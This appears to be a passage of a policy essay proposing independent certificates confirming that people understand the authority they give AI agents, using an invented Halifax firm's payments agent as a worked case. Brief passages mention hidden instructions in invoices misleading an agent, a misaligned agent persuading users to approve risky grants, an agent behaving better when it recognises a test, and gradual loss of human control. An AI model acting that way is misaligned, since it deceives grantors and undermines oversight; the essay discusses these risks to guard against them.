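- *Provable Authority* (2026) would check an organisation's agents against the same record of authority as its human staff, including limits on each transaction and on the total.
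- *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys methods of this kind, some of which use cryptography to prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader set of shared systems outside the agents. These would link actions to the agents and people responsible, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and repair harm. They include certification of an agent's properties and behaviour. Doreen might learn from such a certificate that an agent is reliable, but it wouldn't show whether she knows what she has let the agent do.

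Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the law of agency and the economics of relying on someone else to act. Kolt recognises that the person giving authority often knows much less than the agent. The usual remedies are monitoring, incentives and punishment for misconduct, but Kolt doubts that these will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. The article calls for more visibility into what agents do and clearer rules on liability. These could help Doreen after a mistake, but they wouldn't establish what she had understood beforehand.

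*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three Google DeepMind researchers, comes closest to checking the person who grants the authority. It proposes letting agents hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, an agent would get access only for the immediate task and, where appropriate, only after a human or a third party had approved it. Users would see consent screens explaining the agent's abilities and permissions, and would have to confirm any irreversible action. The paper also proposes training people to delegate well.

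They worry that people will approve requests without thinking, so they suggest adding "cognitive friction" when a decision is important or uncertain, for example by requiring the user to justify her decision. This is closer to Helen's conversation with Doreen than a consent screen is, because Doreen would have to answer in her own words. But somebody would have to judge the answer, because otherwise she could type "because I want to" and continue.

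Tomašev and colleagues do describe an outsider who reviews a grant of authority before it takes effect. They consider an agent that wants to pass some of its permissions to a second agent but may not know enough to judge whether the second one is capable or trustworthy. The first agent might then have to ask an external verifier to check the proposal and approve the transfer. The verifier's role is quite like Helen's, except that the verifier would be checking the judgement of an AI agent. Doreen could still authorise the first agent without talking to anybody.

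## Could a certificate of understanding be required before an AI receives high-stakes authority?

Doreen Pugh can authorise an AI agent on her own, however much is at stake. Under a rule modelled on the LPA, the most serious grants of authority, those above some threshold, would need a certificate from an independent person. It would confirm that the grantor (the person or organisation giving the authority) understands the authority's purpose and scope, and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to obtain it. A public office would then have to register the grant before it took effect. Until then, the agent could prepare work for a person to approve, but could not act alone.

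Several people have proposed parts of this scheme, but nobody appears to have proposed the combination, so it is hypothetical and most of its details are still open.

### The nearest existing proposals

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, suggest "autonomy certificates". Each would state how independently an agent may operate, from level 1, where the user does most of the planning, to level 5, where the user can only watch the agent and switch it off. The developer would submit the agent and a written case for a particular level to an outside body, which would run its own tests before issuing the certificate.

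This independent certification covers the agent rather than the understanding of whoever gives it authority. A company could install an agent with a flawless autonomy certificate without realising that it had given the agent power to change suppliers' bank details.

Other proposals concentrate on registration. Hadfield (2026) wants a registration and identification regime for autonomous agents. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, describes three tiers, the top one requiring a surety bond similar to the one an English deputy takes out. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would link each registered agent to a legal person who answers for it, and software would check each action against the agent's recorded authority before it was taken. Under the IETF's draft standard *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), the user would sign a receipt, and a tamper-evident log would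 record it before the agent did anything. These designs would help to show who authorised what, but none of them seems to require anyone to ask the grantor what they think they are authorising.

Estonia has gone furthest in practice. In June 2026 its prime minister backed official identities for AI agents. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) explains that users should be able to limit an agent to, for example, viewing data, preparing a payment or acting within a financial limit. By October ministers had narrowed the plan to one agent per individual and excluded companies for the time being. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital state, called the draft incomplete and contradictory. One of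 its managers warned that agents with weak security and broad authority from their users could reduce overall security. Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill anyway on 12 November.

An official could use the Estonian code to identify whom an agent is acting for. But the code would be valid even if the user had given the agent far more authority than she realised.

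### Where to set the threshold

An hour's interview would be a small precaution before giving an agent control of a pension fund, but excessive for one that only buys kettles. Money is the obvious measure of the stakes, and a useful figure would be how much the agent could lose before somebody was likely to notice and stop it. A limit on each payment would be a worse measure, because an agent that can spend £500 as often as it likes can empty an account.

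The need for a certificate also depends on whether a person approves each action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out five levels, from A0, at which the agent only observes, to A4, at which it can act alone and pass authority to other agents. At A2 it needs human approval for anything consequential, and at A3 it acts alone within limits. The certificate requirement could reasonably start at A3.

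The threshold for requiring a certificate should be lower for actions that nobody can undo. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants gave the agent wide freedom with low-stakes work but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to other people. They regretted the agent acting without authority more than they regretted its mistakes.

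A rule might require a certificate if an AI agent acts alone and could lose more than £100,000 of a company's money, or a tenth of an individual's savings, before anyone was likely to stop it. It might also require one, whatever the sum, if the agent could do irreversible harm to somebody's health, home or liberty. These figures are guesses, and a legislature would want evidence before choosing any.

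The certificate should also be specific to particular tasks. In discussing how to certify agents, *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that permission to compare products should not automatically include permission to pay for them. Similarly, Doreen might understand an agent's power to pay her gas bill without understanding its power to sell her shares.

### Who certifies, and what they ask

Many of the English exclusions would carry over easily. The agent's supplier could not certify, nor could the supplier's staff or resellers, the grantor's employees, or anyone whose fee depended on the answer. An AI system should probably not certify either, since it might come from the same supplier as the agent or share the agent's blind spots.

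The two-year acquaintance route would not work for grants of authority to AI. Helen knows Doreen well, but she might not be able to tell whether Doreen was describing an agent's settings correctly. The certifier would need to understand the technology, and after the Cornford cases it would be wise to require a professional listed on a public official register. When the grantor is an individual, the certifier could also speak to someone who knows them well, as Scottish certifiers sometimes do.

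Most of Poole J's list from *Public Guardian v RI* has an equivalent:

| What an LPA donor should understand | What the grantor should be able to explain |
|---|---|
| Who the attorneys are | Who supplies the agent, and which other agents it can use |
| The scope of their powers | What it can do without asking, and the most it could lose in a day |
| When they can act | When it starts, and what makes it stop |
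| Which assets the LPA covers | Which accounts, files and contacts it can reach |
| The power to revoke | How to switch it off tonight, and who else can |
| The pros and cons of making the LPA or not | What could go wrong, and what a narrower grant would cost |

The certifier could also ask, "What might the agent do to get this done that you would never do yourself?" An attorney has legal duties about how to behave, for instance to act in the donor's best interests, but an agent has no such duty. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that users hand over not only the task but also considerable authority over how the agent does it.

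The certifier also needs something to check the answers against. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose a written policy for each agent that covers its purpose, authority, information, coordination with others, assurance and how it may evolve. The certifier could first read this policy and the agent's actual settings, then ask the grantor to explain the arrangement without looking at either. Like an English certificate provider, the certifier would have to form a real opinion rather than just sign.

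### Registration, expiry and revocation

The register would need to show who gave the authority, which agent received it, what the agent may do, who certified the grant and when it expires. It should be searchable by certifier, which the English register is not for members of the public. If a certifier turned out to be a fraud, the office could then find every grant that person had approved.

Not everyone should see all of this information, because a thief could exploit knowing that a company's agent can pay £20,000 without asking. Blycha and colleagues suggest that a register need hold only identities and a basic legal record, without the contents of the instruments. A bank could ask whether an agent may make a particular payment and get a yes or no. The technology looks feasible, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a public registry that would let a counterparty verify an agent's credentials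 in milliseconds. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, the counterparty would decide how much to check, depending on the risk of the transaction. This is convenient, but a compulsory scheme would have to make banks check every large payment, because otherwise a company could ignore the rule without anyone noticing.

An LPA has no expiry date, and Owen at 55 is much the same man as he was at 45, when his mother chose him. But the supplier of an AI agent may replace its underlying model several times a year. Under Feng and colleagues' scheme, a change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or working environment can invalidate its certificate, although minor updates would get a quicker review. A certificate of understanding could follow the same rule, and also expire after a year even if nothing had changed. Somebody other than the supplier would have to decide which updates are minor, because the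 supplier would have an incentive to classify them all that way.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents for planning future medical care, shows why people might want such a certificate. One participant liked the idea of an agent that would change with her as she aged, but she worried about continual learning and still preferred the stability of documents such as LPAs.

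When a certificate lapses, the agent could go back to preparing actions for a person to approve. It shouldn't simply stop, because a company might then miss its payroll. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) acknowledges that its own design for certifying agents has no formal protocol for grace periods, re-certification or emergency revocation.

Revoking authority should be much easier than granting it. The grantor should be able to revoke it at any time, without a certifier, and the register should show the change at once. Revoking an AI agent's authority should also end the authority of any other agents it has brought in. Under Blycha and colleagues' design, a single revocation would also end the authority of every agent below the revoked one.

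### A company hands over its payments

Bairstow Fixings, an invented firm in Halifax, sells screws and brackets to builders' merchants. It pays about 400 invoices a month, worth £900,000 in total. The managing director, Keith Bairstow, wants an AI agent to take over this work. The agent would match each invoice with an order and pay anything up to £20,000 without asking for approval.

A company can understand something only through its people, so the certificate has to name a person. Here that person is Gillian Marsh, the finance director, who will authorise and supervise the agent. The certifier is Tunde Bello, an accountant who does no other work for the firm and has no connection with the agent's supplier.

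Bello reads the settings, then talks to Marsh without Keith in the room. He asks her how much the agent could lose over a weekend, and she says £20,000. But that is the limit for one payment, and nobody has set a daily limit. The account usually holds about £600,000, so thirty payments could empty it.

He then asks what happens when a supplier writes to say it has changed banks. Marsh says a clerk rings the supplier to check, because a fake letter fooled them a few years ago. The agent would instead update the details itself if the email came from an address it recognised, so a fraudster who had broken into a supplier's email could redirect every payment to that supplier.

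Bello also asks why they are doing this now. Marsh says that a discount ends on Friday and Keith keeps mentioning it. This is ordinary commercial pressure, not much worse than Siân nagging her mother about an LPA. If Keith had threatened to sack Marsh unless she signed, Bello would have to refuse, even if Marsh could recite every setting.

He doesn't certify the grant that morning. Marsh sets a daily limit of £60,000 and requires a clerk to confirm any new bank details by phone. That afternoon she explains the revised arrangement correctly, Bello signs, and the public office registers the grant.

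Bello and Marsh still don't know whether the agent reads invoices accurately, or whether hidden instructions in an invoice could mislead it. But Marsh is aware of this, has run the agent alongside the clerks for a month, and plans to check a sample of payments every Friday. That seems good enough for a certificate about her understanding. If the law is also meant to ensure that somebody checks the agent, it needs a second certificate of the kind that Feng and colleagues propose.

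Seven months later the supplier replaces the model and lets the agent create assistants to chase refunds. The certificate lapses, and the clerks approve payments again until Bello has talked to Marsh about the changes. If Marsh had left the firm, her successor would have needed a certificate too, because Bello had assessed only Marsh's understanding.

### How many bad grants would certifiers catch?

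Nobody has measured how often English certificate providers are wrong, but an illustration with invented numbers can still show what the answer depends on.

Suppose 10,000 grants a year are above the threshold, and the grantor poorly understands 200 of them. Suppose also that certifiers catch half of these and wrongly refuse 1% of the other 9,800. They would stop 100 poorly understood grants and 98 sound ones. If each interview takes an hour, certifiers would spend 10,000 hours, or 100 hours for each poorly understood grant they catch. At £100 an hour, that is £10,000 per catch.

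| | Bad grants stopped | Sound grants stopped | Hours per bad grant caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bad grants, certifiers catch half | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 200 bad grants, certifiers catch a tenth | 20 | 98 | 500 |
| 1,000 bad grants, certifiers catch half | 500 | 90 | 20 |

In the first case, almost half of all refusals are mistakes, even though certifiers wrongly refuse only 1% of sound grants. The share of poorly understood grants among those that go ahead falls from 2% to about 1%.

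Whether this is worth £10,000 depends on how much the bad grants would have cost. Many would have done no harm, because people often use things they don't understand without anything going wrong. If one in ten would have led to a loss, the average loss would need to be over £100,000 to cover the cost of the interviews alone. This is another reason to set the threshold high.

Refusing the 98 sound grants may not do much harm, because the grantor can usually try again. Marsh, for example, lost a morning. But some refusals would do more harm, such as one that delays an agent a hospital needs to schedule operations.

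The bottom row of the table suggests that the rule's efficiency depends heavily on where the bad grants are. If poor understanding is concentrated among, say, small firms buying their first agent, a rule limited to them could be five times as efficient as one that also covers large companies with specialist staff.

### Can anybody understand an AI agent well enough?

AI agents make decisions that nobody can interpret (Kolt, 2026). If the developers can't explain why an agent acts as it does, it may seem unreasonable to ask Marsh to explain it, and even more unreasonable to ask Bello to assess her answers.

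But Doreen can't explain what goes on in Owen's head either. She has to understand what the powers she gives him would let him do with her money. The equivalent questions about an AI agent are what it can access, what limits it has and how it can be stopped, and a certifier can look up the answers. This reply is weaker for agents with very broad authority, because the grantor can learn little from their limits about what they will actually do. If Bello thinks nobody could foresee the important consequences of a grant, the law could treat that as a reason to refuse it.

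Doreen has also known Owen all his life, whereas Marsh first encountered the agent last month. An LPA certificate can leave the donor to judge the attorney's character, because the donor usually has decades of evidence about it. The training that Tomašev and colleagues propose can't replace thirty years of acquaintance, but a company can test an agent in ways that Doreen can't test Owen. For example, it can run the agent on a thousand old invoices and compare the results with what the clerks paid.

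Agents may also lack the usual motive for abuse, which is personal gain. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that AI agents, unlike human helpers, get no private benefit from the content they access for their users. But that argument is about access to websites and doesn't cover the agent's supplier, which might earn commission when the agent chooses one bank over another. The certifier should ask the grantor to say who makes money from the agent's choices.

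### Would certifiers stop paying attention?

Any scheme based on consent risks becoming routine. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that cookie banners have led to habituation rather than informed consent, and predicts the same if agents ask permission for every decision. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the prompts went on. A professional who conducted eight interviews a day might likewise start writing "grantor understands limits" without listening.

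An interview is harder to get through without paying attention than a prompt, because somebody has to think of the next question. The public office could also test the certifiers by sending them actors who play finance directors with a serious misunderstanding, then publishing how many certifiers noticed. This would be awkward to arrange with elderly donors and their friends, but quite practical with a register of paid professionals. It would also supply the real error rates that are missing from the illustration.

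The number of agents is a more serious difficulty, because no certifier could interview anyone about each one. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, predicts billions of them, "swarming, merging, splitting, and dissolving at machine speed."

The certificate could be required only when a human gives authority to the first agent in a chain. That agent could pass on some of its authority to others, but never more than it had. Blycha and colleagues include a ceiling of this kind, which narrows the authority at each step. Bello would then need to ask Marsh whether the agent may create other agents and what their combined limit is. A million such interviews a year would take the equivalent of about 600 full-time people, which is a lot but feasible.

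The objection that certification causes delay is harder to answer. A trading firm that wants to change its AI agents' authority every hour can't see a certifier each time. It could get a certificate for the widest authority it expects to use and change the settings freely within that limit. This is sensible, but it encourages applicants to ask for more authority than they need.

### Authority that grows a little at a time

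If a certificate were required only for grants above a set amount, a company could avoid it by giving its agent authority over £90,000 in March and another £90,000 in June. This might also happen unintentionally, because people who find an agent useful tend to give it more to do.

The threshold should therefore apply to the total. *AI-GRACE* (2026) argues that an organisation's decision to deploy an agent should cover everything the agent may do, including simultaneous actions, the order of actions and their combined exposure. *Provable Authority* would enforce limits on the total by setting aside part of the allowance before each transaction. But the public office can add up small grants only if it knows about them, so companies would have to register even grants far below the threshold, perhaps automatically. Many would object to telling the state about every minor piece of software they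 authorise.

Even this would miss authority that nobody formally grants. If the agent only recommends payments, but a clerk approves all 400 every month without reading any, the agent controls the payments just as much as if Marsh had authorised it, even though the clerk formally decides. There is never a moment when anybody could call in a certifier.

The same problem may exist on a much larger scale. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the main systems of society through a series of small steps, without any hostile AI or sudden breakthrough, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe. If every firm in Halifax handed its payments to an AI agent, each finance director could be correctly certified as understanding exactly what she was doing. But ten years later, there might be no one in the town who remembered how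 to run a payments department, and the firms couldn't take the authority back even if they wanted to.

The certifier's question about pressure wouldn't help either. Marsh could truthfully say that nobody is pressuring her, and add that their competitors have all done it and they have to do the same. English law on undue pressure is about what one person does to another, and doesn't treat competition as a reason to refuse a certificate.

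*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, which it describes as assuming uninterrupted technological progress. But even without a catastrophe, a check on individual grants can't control their total, just as driving tests don't prevent traffic jams. The register could help a little, because a government could use it to count how many hospitals or banks had handed over a particular job and limit that number. Someone other than the certifier would need to decide the limit.

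### What if the AI has shaped the answers?

Owen could prepare his mother for Helen's questions. An AI agent could prepare everyone who uses it for similar questions, and would probably do it better. Marsh may have learned what she knows about the agent by asking it, and Keith may have asked it to write the case for its own installation. This doesn't have to be sinister, since asking an AI system how it works is often the quickest way to find out.

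Feng and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose objectives conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. It could also explain itself in a way that made a broad grant sound routine. Marsh would repeat the explanation fluently and pass the check. Bello might be misled too if he used a model from the same supplier to summarise the settings or suggest his questions.

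Bello can partly protect himself by reading the settings directly and asking Marsh where she got her information. A better test would be to describe three invented invoices to Marsh, ask her to predict what the agent will do with each, and then run them. If she expects the agent to query a duplicate and it pays the duplicate, she has misunderstood something, however good her explanation was. The test wouldn't catch an agent that recognised it and behaved better than usual, but that would be a problem with the agent, which talking to Marsh couldn't fix.

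### Other ways to limit the damage

Simpler safeguards could easily have prevented both of Marsh's mistakes without Bello. If the bank had insisted on a daily limit, or the supplier had made phone checks the default, her misunderstanding would hardly have mattered. The certificate therefore has to be compared with such safeguards, several of which protect even people who understand nothing.

| Safeguard | Does it help a grantor who misunderstands? | Main weakness |
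|---|---|---|
| Certificate of understanding | Yes, if the certifier notices | Covers only the day of the interview |
| Spending limit | Yes, if it is low enough | Does nothing about harm that isn't financial |
| Reversible grant | Yes, if somebody notices in time | Nobody can undo some actions |
| Continuing supervision | Partly | Supervisors get tired, and cost money for as long as the agent works |

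A spending limit is the cheapest safeguard. With a limit of £60,000 a day, Bairstow Fixings could lose at most £180,000 over a three-day weekend, whatever Marsh believes or the agent does. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends spending caps partly because they work even when a service can't tell whether it is dealing with a person or an agent, an advantage the certificate lacks. But somebody has to choose the limit, and Marsh thought she already had one. A limit also can't stop an agent from emailing the firm's customer list to a competitor.

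Reversibility can mean that the grantor can take back the authority, or that somebody can undo what the agent has done. Loosemore recommends the second kind, a fresh request for confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible, and a receipt so that the person can challenge the result. A bank could hold payments to new accounts for 24 hours, which would give Marsh time to spot a fraud, though it would also annoy some honest suppliers. A delay like this isn't much use for an agent that trades shares or decides which patients a doctor sees first.

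Of the four, only supervision could catch problems that begin after the grant and cause no obvious loss. Marsh's Friday sample is a modest version. If eight of the month's 400 payments are wrong and she checks 30, she has slightly less than an even chance of picking at least one of the eight. After a few months she would probably find an error. The law of agency already assumes supervision. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes an American legal restatement for the principle that the person giving authority must retain the capacity to assess the agent, instruct it and end the relationship.

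For an ordinary company like Bairstow Fixings, limits and a delay on new payees should probably come first, followed by supervision. An interview would add something, as it did for Marsh, but making it compulsory would be hard to justify when the firm can reverse its decision on any working day.

The argument for a compulsory certificate is much stronger when the grantor won't be able to supervise the AI later. Suppose Parliament one day allowed Doreen to authorise an AI agent to manage her money after she had lost mental capacity. She could not then supervise it, raise its limits or switch it off. Signing would be her last informed decision about the agent, and it would be reckless to let her make it with only the supplier's website to guide her. A certificate would not be enough, because the agent might run for fifteen years on models that didn't exist when she signed. A person such as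 Siân would have to take over the supervision, with the power to end the arrangement, and the certifier should ask Doreen who that person will be.
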